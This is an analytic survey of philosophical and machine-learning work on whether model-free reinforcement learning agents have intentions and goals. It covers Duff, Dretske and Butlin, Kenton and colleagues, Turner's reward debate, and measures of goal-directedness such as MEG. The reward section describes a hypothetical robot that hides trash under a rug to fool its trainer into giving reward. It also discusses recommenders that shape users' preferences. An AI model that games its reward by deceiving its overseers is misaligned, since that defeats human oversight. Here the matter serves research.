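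Schlosser's account helps proponents of intention without planning less than they suggest. He allows an intentional act to be automatic only if the person formed a relevant conscious intention at some point. The woman in the hall meets this condition because she once used the switch to get light and can still say so. A Q-table never had a conscious intention, so its habits don't meet the condition. The comparison with human habits therefore shows that someone can act intentionally without planning at that moment, but it leaves open whether they must have thought about the act earlier.

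To define intention without mentioning planning or consciousness, Ashton and Franklin borrow from Antony Duff's philosophy of criminal law. On Duff's definition, someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if she wants the outcome, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), argues that intended action needs no prior deliberation. In his example, an old man drops his shopping and a bystander picks it up for him without first deciding to. Duff argues that we would suppose the bystander had decided subconsciously only because we already regard the action as intended. On his account, an action is intended if the agent does it for a reason, and the agent intends the results that form part of that reason.

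Duff also explains why wanting an outcome is not enough to intend it. A man on his afternoon walk is thinking how much he would like to meet Pat, and he meets her because she happens to be on the same path. He wanted the outcome and his action produced it, but he had not realised that Pat might be there, so he did not take the path in order to meet her. The belief condition excludes such cases, and it is the hardest condition for a model-free agent to satisfy.

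### Reward as desire, training as belief

Ashton and Franklin apply the definition as follows. If a reinforcement learning agent's reward function gives more reward for one outcome than for others, it is plausible to say that the agent desires that outcome. During training, the agent tries various actions, and the training program raises the probability of those that more often lead to the outcome. After training, the agent follows its policy, which favours an action because of what that action led to during training. So one could argue that the agent believes the action might produce the outcome and acts on that belief.

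In the maze with cheese on the right and water on the left, the agent learned to go right because going right led to cheese, which earned more reward than water. If the cheese had been on the left during training, the agent would now go left. The training history therefore rules out the kind of coincidence by which the man met Pat, and ruling out such coincidences is a large part of the belief condition's purpose.

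But Ashton and Franklin admit that they may be "stretching belief too far". A model-free agent has no model, so it does not know whether the outcome is possible from its current state. Outcome devaluation exposes the same difficulty. Both sides roughly accept that intention requires a desire and a belief about what the action brings about. They disagree about whether a policy that exists because going right leads to cheese contains the belief that it does.

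The experience would give a person a belief that she could use for other purposes. Someone who has learned that a switch works the light can use the switch to signal to a neighbour, and can leave it alone when others are asleep. The maze agent's experience gave it the number 0.9, which is useful only for choosing "right" over the alternatives. This is a good reason to think Ashton and Franklin's doubt is justified, at least for agents that store their values in a table.

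### Failure and disappointment

Ashton and Franklin consider another of Duff's tests as an alternative, under which an agent intends the effects whose absence would make her action a failure in her own eyes when she acts. A later chapter of Duff's book, *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, distinguishes these from side effects that the agent merely foresees. One of Duff's examples is Mrs Hyam, who poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and lit it to frighten her into leaving town. Mrs Hyam would have failed if the house had not caught fire. She also made work for the fire brigade, but she would not have failed at anything if no fire engine had come.

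For agents that estimate future reward, Ashton and Franklin suggest a similar test based on disappointment. They do not work it out in detail, but it could use the error that Q-learning calculates in each update, which is negative when an action turns out worse than expected. If an experimenter secretly removes the cheese, the agent's estimated reward for eating is 1 but it gets 0, so the error is −1. If she instead removes the crumbs the agent usually leaves, the reward is unchanged and the error is 0. The test correctly classifies the cheese as an aim and the crumbs as a side effect.

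The prediction error gives worse answers in other cases, because it measures missing reward rather than missing cheese. If the experimenter replaces the cheese with a warm lamp that also earns a reward of 1, the error is 0, although someone who went to the kitchen for cheese and found a lamp would not have got what she went for. If the cheese is there but the experimenter has switched off the reward, the error is −1, although the agent got what it supposedly came for.

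The test can also misclassify a sign of reward as a goal. Suppose the agent has learned that turning right rings a bell if there is cheese that day. If it turns right and the bell stays silent, its estimate of future reward falls, but nobody would say it turned right in order to ring the bell. A person can tell bad news from failure, which is why Duff's test refers to how things look to that person.

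The test cannot be applied to some agents. A policy trained by the basic policy-gradient method has no estimates of future reward. Other methods train a second network, called a critic, to make those estimates, but an engineer can delete the critic once the policy is frozen. Deleting it doesn't change anything the agent does, so it would be odd if that removed the agent's intentions.

Ashton and Franklin argue that intent is a mental state of the actor, so we should judge it by the model or other means the actor used to form its strategy. For a model-free agent, that means the training data or whatever generated them. They conclude that one can perhaps call such an agent intentional only together with its training environment. They compare it to Simon's example of someone who has solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but cannot explain her solution without a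 puzzle in front of her.

This fits badly with Duff's test, which concerns the agent's view at the time of acting. The training environment is in the past, and a frozen policy has no access to it. An observer may well need to know about the environment to work out what the behaviour is for, but that does not make the environment part of an intention. Justifying the stronger claim requires a reason to think that the past itself can give a system goals.

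### How learning can give behaviour a goal

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered such a reason. Butlin explains Dretske's theory with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and learning connects that visual state to pecking. The connection forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. According to Dretske, this is how the state comes to represent red pellets, and the pecking becomes an action governed by something like a thought.

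Butlin considers this too generous because it would also count AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as an agent. Training gave AlexNet internal patterns that occur with pictures of pandas and connected them to the output "panda", but AlexNet pursues no goal. Its outputs do not affect which picture comes next, and its training method could not have exploited such an effect even if there were one. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about what outputs lead to must influence the learning, and that the learning must promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction. Q-learning qualifies because it credits a reward to the earlier actions that made it possible.

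Butlin compares this with biological functions. The function of a heart is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. Learning from feedback also preserves features because of their effects, so it can give them functions too. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A gas leak may persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. To exclude such cases, Butlin relies on the particular way learning from feedback produces complex behaviour, and he attributes goals to whole systems only if the learning was sensitive to instrumental value.

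One advantage of this account is that it explains what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone replaces the cheese room with a pit after training. The frozen agent turns right and falls in. Given its history, we can say that it failed to do what it had learned to do. From this run alone, we could equally say that it was aiming for the pit.

But Butlin's account classifies systems very differently from a devaluation test. On his account, a Q-learner that cannot plan is an agent, but a program that plans a route from a map supplied by its programmer is not, because it has learned nothing. He says explicitly that his sense of "goal" is not meant to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. So we can't use his account to predict whether an agent will find new means when the old ones stop working.

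Dennett questioned why Dretske required the relevant connections to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could have produced them. Butlin replies that without this requirement thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He grants that this is not a full defence. The reply would probably not have persuaded Dennett, who was willing to attribute a very thin sort of belief to thermostats.

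### Agents as systems that would have adapted

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently, a definition that doesn't mention functions. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

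Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the cheese is on the right only a tenth of the time. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way. Its choice depends on what the choice brings about, which makes it an agent.

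The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for example because it lasts for many trials. This makes the criterion much easier to meet than the outcome devaluation test, in which the animal must adjust before it has any new experience of the action. The Q-learner that made seven trips to the spoiled cheese fails the devaluation test but meets this criterion, because it eventually changed its behavior.

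Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This shows that reaching a particular square was only a means of getting the cheese.

The adaptation stops when learning stops. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep turning it on when the room is cold. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when taken together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a policy as an agent but generally not the frozen policy that results. A network with a memory could be an exception, because it might learn in training to detect when its actions have new effects and then keep adapting after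 its parameters are frozen.

Butlin, by contrast, thinks frozen policies are still agents because the right kind of learning explains their outputs. He wants to explain why a system does what it does, while Kenton and colleagues want to identify which systems would respond if the consequences of their actions changed. The field has no agreed definition of an agent that would settle the disagreement. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. They also want the field to study agents that keep adapting, instead of treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution.

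The adaptation criterion helps to check claims about intent. Ashton and Franklin argue that whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means, so a recommender system built to maximise engagement might intend to change its users' preferences. To apply the criterion, we ask whether the system would have learned to recommend different things if users' preferences had responded differently to its recommendations. If so, its influence on their preferences is not just a side effect.

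Kenton and colleagues apply this to a proposed safeguard, in which designers reward the system for the clicks a user model predicts instead of for actual clicks. They show that the safeguard may fail if the designers built the user model from past click data, because the way recommendations change people still affects the model's predictions, and through them the policy.

The criterion's results depend on how finely one describes the system. In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor uses those estimates to choose one. If one models them separately, there are two agents by this criterion. The actor's objective is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's objective is an accurate estimate. If one models them as a single unit, there is one agent, with an incentive to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends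 on the description, so any question about whether a system is after reward has to specify the system.

### Does reward become what the agent wants?

Ashton and Franklin take the agent's desire from its reward function, but a frozen policy acts without using that function. If the policy still contains a desire, that desire must have come from training, and it need not be a desire for reward.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents usually will not be "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He specified in a later note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods.

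Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner asks why it would seize the button. Training has never strengthened a tendency to act to get button presses, because the robot was thinking about trash. Turner thinks such a tendency would grow most directly if the robot were already making some decisions to get reward. He allows that training could also build one from a mere prediction that something will be rewarding, but he sees no reason to expect this in particular.

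Turner argues that selecting for policies that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce policies that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it did not make this our main aim.

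Mathematicians have proved that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner notes that agents in the real world do not meet the conditions of these theorems. Any agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and an agent that never tries the reward button may never learn to seek it.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to do better than trying to complete the task. He therefore expected gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, to select for the reward-seeking policy over time.

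Steve Byrnes took a position in between, saying only that the agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. Early in training, reward and task completion may go together, and the agent might come to want either or both. Christiano replied that incomplete exploration would plausibly make an agent want task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden made a similar point about training on human ratings, where a system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes answered that training does not always favour the policy with slightly higher reward, because other features of training, such as regularization (a pressure that typically favours simpler networks), can favour a different one.

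Suppose that in one task out of twenty the robot cannot get the trash into the bin but can hide it under a rug, which fools the trainer into pressing the button. A policy that aims at button presses can earn reward on all twenty tasks, while one that aims at trash in the bin can earn it on only nineteen. Over a long training run this difference may be enough to favour the first policy, provided that the robot ever tries hiding trash there. If the trainer is never fooled, both policies earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either.

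Christiano's argument is strongest for capable systems whose training often rewards something other than the task, and has little force for a small policy that has no concept of reward. Even where Turner is right, he has shown only that one cannot read a policy's desires off its reward function, not that trained policies lack desires. One could repair Ashton and Franklin's argument by saying that the robot desires trash in the bin, but one would then need evidence that its policy is organised around that outcome rather than something else that correlated with the reward.

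Reward can most safely be identified with an agent's desires when the agent plans, because it then calculates future reward as it chooses. In the comments on Turner's later post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one reader pointed out that planning by Monte Carlo tree search maximises reward directly, and Turner agreed with much of the comment. The point is awkward for Ashton and Franklin, who wanted to show that an agent can have intentions without planning.

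### Two identical networks

Two networks could have the same structure and the same parameter values but different origins. An engineer might have trained one to find cheese in mazes, while a machine generated the other's values at random and happened to produce the same ones.

On Butlin's account, only the trained network is an agent. He likewise accepts that the philosophers' "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Ashton and Franklin's conclusion also excludes the chance network, because it has no training environment. Kenton and colleagues would generally count neither frozen network as an agent by itself, but only the trained one came from a process that would have produced a different network for different mazes.

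Such accidents are common on a small scale. If the table for a three-cell corridor is filled with random numbers, "right" will have the higher value in both cells where the agent must choose one time in four. But a network that chose at random among four actions in 100 situations would choose correctly in all of them only about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. If a network solves mazes reliably, we can therefore be sure that training or design produced it.

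The two networks will do the same thing in every situation, including ones new to both. If the engineer trains both further in the same way, they will also learn the same things. So an observer who knows that their parameters are identical can't improve her predictions by finding out which one had been trained.

History helps if she does not know this. Suppose she has seen each network succeed in five simple mazes. If she knows that one was trained on thousands of similar mazes, she has good reason to expect it to succeed in a sixth. If all she knows about the other is that it came from a random-number machine, its five successes look like luck. She is using history as evidence about what the parameters do, and she could get the same evidence by testing the networks further or examining them.

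A policy's training history also helps predict what the same training process will produce next. Suppose a company retrains its recommender every week. Each week's policy is frozen, but if a regulator bans one way of keeping users hooked, next week's policy may use another. To foresee this, the regulator has to look beyond this week's network and treat the whole training process as the thing that adapts, as Kenton and colleagues do.

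Butlin discusses a more realistic pair: a reinforcement learning agent and a second network trained to copy its behavior by supervised learning, in which the training data give the correct output for each input. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training did not depend on the consequences of its outputs. But if the copy is perfect, it is as dangerous as the original, and a safety rule that applied only to agents in Butlin's sense would not cover it.

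A network's history matters more for responsibility. Suppose each network controls a warehouse robot, and each robot injures someone by taking a short cut. Investigators may find that whoever trained the trained network chose to reward speed and did not penalise collisions. The only choice they will find behind the chance network is the decision to use it. But if the company knew that the networks were identical and had seen the trained one take dangerous short cuts, it is equally to blame for using either. The training history helps to distribute blame among people, but it does not show that the trained network itself deserves any.

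Duff's definition doesn't distinguish the trained network from the other one either. It concerns what the actor wants and believes when she acts, and at that time the two networks are internally identical. If the trained network wants the cheese and believes that turning right will get it, the other seems to as well. Ashton and Franklin could avoid this by adopting Dretske's view that what a state represents depends on how it came about. Otherwise they must choose between Duff's definition and the claim that a model-free agent has intentions only in conjunction with its training environment.

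## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer can watch what a network does without knowing anything about its training or parameters. On Dennett's account, she can credit it with a goal if doing so predicts its behaviour better than any other practical method. Dennett gave no procedure for calculating how much better, but several researchers have since supplied one. In their methods, the observer works out what a system with a certain goal would do, then checks how closely the real system's behaviour matches. Because the observer does all the planning, a system can score well without planning anything itself.

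### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) sets out two ways of describing a system. A device description gives the rule that maps the system's inputs to its outputs, while an agent description gives what the system optimises, from which its outputs can be worked out. Anything can be described either way, so the paper compares how probable each description makes the observed behaviour.

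Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description "if it is too cold, start heating" and the agent description "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go at a high level even without the program's tree search. A device description of this network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description is just that it wants to win at Go. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there may be strong reason to take the intentional stance toward a system even if it is entirely reactive. They call the network reactive because it works without tree search, although that alone does not show what happens inside it.

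To make the comparison, write x for the inputs a system received and y for the actions it took. Let D be the probability of y given x if the system is a device, averaged over many possible devices, and let G be the same probability if it is an agent, averaged over many possible goals. An observer who starts out undecided should then believe that the system is an agent with probability

P(agent | x, y) = G / (G + D)

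The averages give less weight to devices with longer descriptions. In the general version of the method, a device whose description takes ℓ bits gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. A device whose description includes a long list of numbers therefore starts with almost no weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their device description, each move depends only on the previous move and whatever is directly in front (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). With 24 such combinations and four possible moves, there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. In their agent description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the best route but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability under the two descriptions. A lower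 number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
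| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path is about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent, which gives a probability of 0.999 that it is one. The slow path is also classified as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule would have led there. For the path that changed direction, the agent description does better than the device description only if it allows the goal to change. Otherwise its score rises to 92.1, which is worse than the device description's.

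For the random path, the probability of a device is 0.92, even though both descriptions predict the moves poorly. The formula only compares the two descriptions, so a high probability of a device can mean either that the observer has found a good rule or just that she hasn't found a good goal.

The result for the path along the walls depends on which goals the observer considers. Shah thought that a program that escapes mazes by following a wall is somewhat goal-directed, while Orseau and colleagues say that such behaviour stops seeming agent-like once an observer sees the simple rule behind it. But the agents in their calculation could have only balloons as goals, so it did not test whether "avoid walls" or "find the exit" would have predicted the path.

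The experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so these results describe only its paths. That fits Dennett's theory, but anyone who agrees with Block will say that what is inside the triangle matters and that the test leaves it out.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Classifying a system as an "agent" or a "device" doesn't show how strongly a goal shapes its behaviour. To measure this, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a goal than by guessing at random.

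MacDermott and colleagues represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. A system can have a goal and pursue it badly, so the observer needs predictions for every level of competence, measured by average utility. For each level, they use the policy that achieves that average utility but is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which is where the term "maximum entropy" comes from. They choose this policy in order to assume nothing about the system except its goal and how good it is at achieving it.

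In the standard kind of reinforcement learning environment, these are the "soft-optimal" policies, which choose action a in state s with probability

π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Q is an action value, calculated assuming that later choices will be equally random. The rationality parameter β sets how competent the policy is. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more often.

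The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then

MEG = max over β of E [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system really does. In other words, the observer picks the value of β that predicts the system best, and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. A soft-optimal mouse goes toward the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). The best predictor of the real mouse is the one that also does so 80% of the time, which has β = log 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. Its average log probability is

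0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess has a log probability of log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the prediction is perfect (log probability 0), and the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

Scores add up over decisions, so a mouse that goes to the cheese ten times out of ten scores 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. In this example, predicting from the goal gives the mouse's ten choices 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the probability that random guessing gives them. Scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable, because longer tasks include more decisions.

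MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect, and that multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change the score. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

A model-free agent can get the maximum score. The Q-learner in the cheese and water maze always went to the cheese, so it scores 0.69 for preferring cheese to water, counting only the choice at the start. Suppose the designer then freezes its policy and the cheese goes bad. The agent still scores 0.69 for the old utilities. It also scores 0.69 for new utilities that make the cheese worthless, because it now reliably makes the worse choice. The score correctly shows that the agent's behaviour is organised around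 the two rooms, but it doesn't measure whether the agent could respond to a change in what the rooms are worth.

### Measuring policies near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff running along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. The goal square gives a reward of 10, cliff squares give −10 and other squares −1. For each policy, they calculated the score for this reward. They also searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, among those a small neural network could compute from the agent's position. An observer would need such a search if, for example, she suspected a recommender system of influencing its users' preferences but did not know in which direction.

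One experiment varied how often policies that usually chose the best action acted randomly instead. At the lowest rate of random behaviour, 10%, the policy scored 2.4 when measured against the reward and 26.1 against the best utility function found. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1. The scores fell towards zero because a policy that acts randomly is not directed at any outcome.

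The fall is surprisingly steep, given that a fully optimal policy for the one-square goal scored 37.8 for the reward. This is probably because of the cliff. A competent agent pursuing the reward would almost never step off the edge, so when a policy randomly does so a few times, the model that best predicts it is one of a barely rational agent. A policy can therefore have a clear aim and still score poorly because of rare but serious mistakes.

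The other experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to two, three and then four. Optimal policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when measured against the reward. MacDermott and colleagues say the scores fell overall because more policies do well at an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When measured against the best utility function found, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal than the rewarded one predicted its behaviour better.

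With a one-square goal, the search found utility functions that scored 34.3 on average, less than the 37.8 for the reward itself. The search improves its utility function in small steps and can get stuck before it finds the best one, so its scores are lower bounds.

### When a means looks like an end

Suppose a rat can affect whether it gets pellets only by affecting whether a lever goes down. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the rat must then score at least as high for the lever as for the pellets, if each score uses the utility function that best predicts the rat's behaviour.

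For any utility function for pellets, we can define one for the lever by giving each lever position the average utility of the pellets that follow from it. Every policy then has the same average utility under both functions, so both lead to the same predictions. This means that for any desire for pellets, some desire about the lever predicts behaviour equally well, and another may predict it better. MacDermott and colleagues call a means such as the lever a pseudo-terminal goal, because the animal's behaviour makes it look like something wanted for its own sake.

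This helps an observer who worries about distant goals. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, any sign that it is aiming at next week will also appear in its effects on tomorrow. But the theorem also means that an observer cannot tell from a high MEG score whether a goal is instrumental or final. Outcome devaluation and the approach of Kenton and colleagues can distinguish the two because both change the situation, whereas MEG scores behaviour in the situation as it is.

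### What the score depends on

The score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If the variables are the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one can always say that its goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving out actions and considering only outcomes, such as the system's position. Another option is to penalise complicated utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues do with complicated descriptions. An observer who leaves out the outcome a system pursues may also get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues reply that a score measures the evidence in a particular set of variables, so a low one does not show that the system has no goal.

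Leaving actions out of the utility function is not always enough. On a grid without wind, the squares an agent visited reveal every move it made, so a utility function that rewards exactly that sequence of squares again gives any deterministic policy the maximum score. The observer therefore also has to limit which utility functions she allows, and the score will depend on that limit.

Recordings of a system's behaviour are not enough to calculate MEG, because the observer must also know what would have happened under other policies. MacDermott and colleagues concede this, but point out that an observer who can run policies in the environment does not need an explicit causal model. That is easy if the agent runs in a simulator. For a trading program in a real market, the observer would have to build a simulation, and any mistakes in it would affect the score.

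The calculation may also take too much computation to be feasible for large problems, as MacDermott and colleagues accept. Their experiments ran on a laptop, and CliffWorld has only 40 squares. They hope to scale the method up by using neural networks as utility functions and estimating the averages from samples, though this would give only an approximate lower bound. Researchers have since used simpler measures for language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the models' performance with what their abilities allow, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares their moves on a grid with optimal ones.

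The score also depends on which situations the policy gets into. Two agents could have the same policy except at a fork near the start, where one turns left into a room where both would fetch cheese perfectly, and the other turns right into a room where both would wander about. The first would score high and the second close to zero, although they would behave identically in either room. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating scores under deliberately changed conditions, an approach similar to that of Kenton and colleagues, to find goals that still predict behaviour after a distribution shift. They left this to future work, along with a proposal to define utility functions over a network's internal states instead of outcomes in the world.

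### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with variations on the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as optimal pursuit. A stone whose goal is to get cheese is also doing as well as it can, because it cannot move. The same is true of a mouse whose goal is to collect black holes, if every route leads into the black hole.

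If the observer counts only whether the mouse or stone reaches its object, MEG gives a score of 0 in all three cases, because behaviour makes no difference to the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone case. They object that 0 is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so all behaviours there count as equally goal-directed. The objection is weak if a score of 0 means that there is no evidence either way.

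In a more troubling variation on the example, the mouse does not know that the cheese is gone and searches every corner. Its search is good evidence that it wants something, but its score for cheese is still 0, because MEG depends only on what the mouse's behaviour can bring about in the real environment. The observer has to consider the mouse's beliefs to recognise what it is doing.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely one should describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry, and it might want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. An experimenter could rule out some of these descriptions by offering it other food, but she could always divide the remaining ones further. The same problem arises in CliffWorld, where the policy trained on the four-square goal scored 18.9 for that goal and 35.4 for a narrower one. This raises the question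 of whether behaviour can ever single out one goal.

The last example has two mice that can see each other's decisions. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG treats everything outside the agent as an environment that does not reason about it. Game theory can model both mice, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation for trading agents, whose environment consists largely of other traders.

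Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system would not settle the matter either, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a mouse that has learned to find cheese may represent only "something yellow". They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, since the networks only sorted data points, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that their method of reading the weights may have failed. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera had previously tried to detect goal-directedness from a network's activations rather than its weights.

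Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, but they think the measures can be useful if people state the assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings.

Researchers also disagree about whether dependence on the observer is a defect. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) treats agency as relative to a frame of reference and suggests one could choose among frames by how well they predict or explain. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective instead of a system, and proposes looking for agency in how systems process information.

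A MEG score depends on the choice of environment, variables and permitted utility functions, much as speed depends on a frame of reference. Two observers who agree on these choices will get the same score for the same policy, which is the kind of objectivity Dennett claimed for the intentional stance. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a general formula for converting a score for "cheese" into a score for "food". A score is therefore of little use to a regulator unless it is reported with the choices behind it.

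### Any behaviour can look rational

All these calculations assume that the observer knows the real environment or can experiment with it. The observer may instead suppose that the system has false beliefs about its environment, which would explain why the mouse searches for cheese that is gone. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) allow any such beliefs and find that every system can then be interpreted as a rational agent.

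An interpretation in their sense is an imaginary environment that includes a success signal, which the system may be unable to observe. The system counts as rational if its policy maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. An interpretation is trivial if success comes regardless of what the system does, because every policy is then optimal. A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one, so that the interpretation predicts exactly what the system will do.

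*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a policy can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic. For example, suppose a device runs in circles. We can interpret it as believing that each step round the circle has a small chance of success, and that a single step off the circle would make success permanently impossible. Running in circles is then the only rational thing for it to do. The same method works for any deterministic policy. It fails for a policy that acts at random, because that policy's chance of success is an average over several alternatives, at least one of which must do as well as the average.

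If every deterministic system is the perfect agent for some combination of beliefs and goals, then optimal behaviour has no special feature that an observer could look for. McGregor and colleagues call this "a 'no-go theorem'" of a sort, and direct it at Orseau and colleagues, who hoped to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this is possible even in principle.

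The theorem does not show that all interpretations are equally good, but McGregor and colleagues say that their framework cannot yet rank them. Dennett's account of real patterns suggests a way to do so. The observer interprets the device that runs in circles as believing that any action it doesn't take leads to doom, so describing its beliefs requires listing everything it does. That interpretation is no shorter than the device's own rule and predicts nothing that the rule does not. "It wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the list of numbers in AlphaGo's network. The approach of Orseau and colleagues still works, despite the theorem, if the observer penalises long descriptions of beliefs and goals as heavily as long rules.

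The advantage of describing a system as an agent depends on limits to computation. Orseau and colleagues note that if computing time is not counted, one can describe any agent as a device by adding a program that works out the best actions for a given goal. This program has a fixed length, so calling something an agent can shorten its description by only a limited number of bits. The advantage grows if computing time is counted as well as length, as in Dennett's Game of Life example.

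The beliefs in these interpretations can differ from what any sensible observer would believe. McGregor and colleagues give an example of an agent that needs to succeed only once. Its first step usually succeeds and takes it to a place where action A would succeed again. Otherwise, say one time in ten, the first step fails and takes it to a place where action B would succeed. The agent cannot tell the two places apart. B is the better choice because the agent needs another chance only if the first step failed. It then acts as if it were certain to be in the second place, although the odds are nine to one against. A lookup table with the entry "now do B" would behave the same way, so even a perfect match between a policy and a set of beliefs does not show that the system holds those beliefs or estimates any probabilities.

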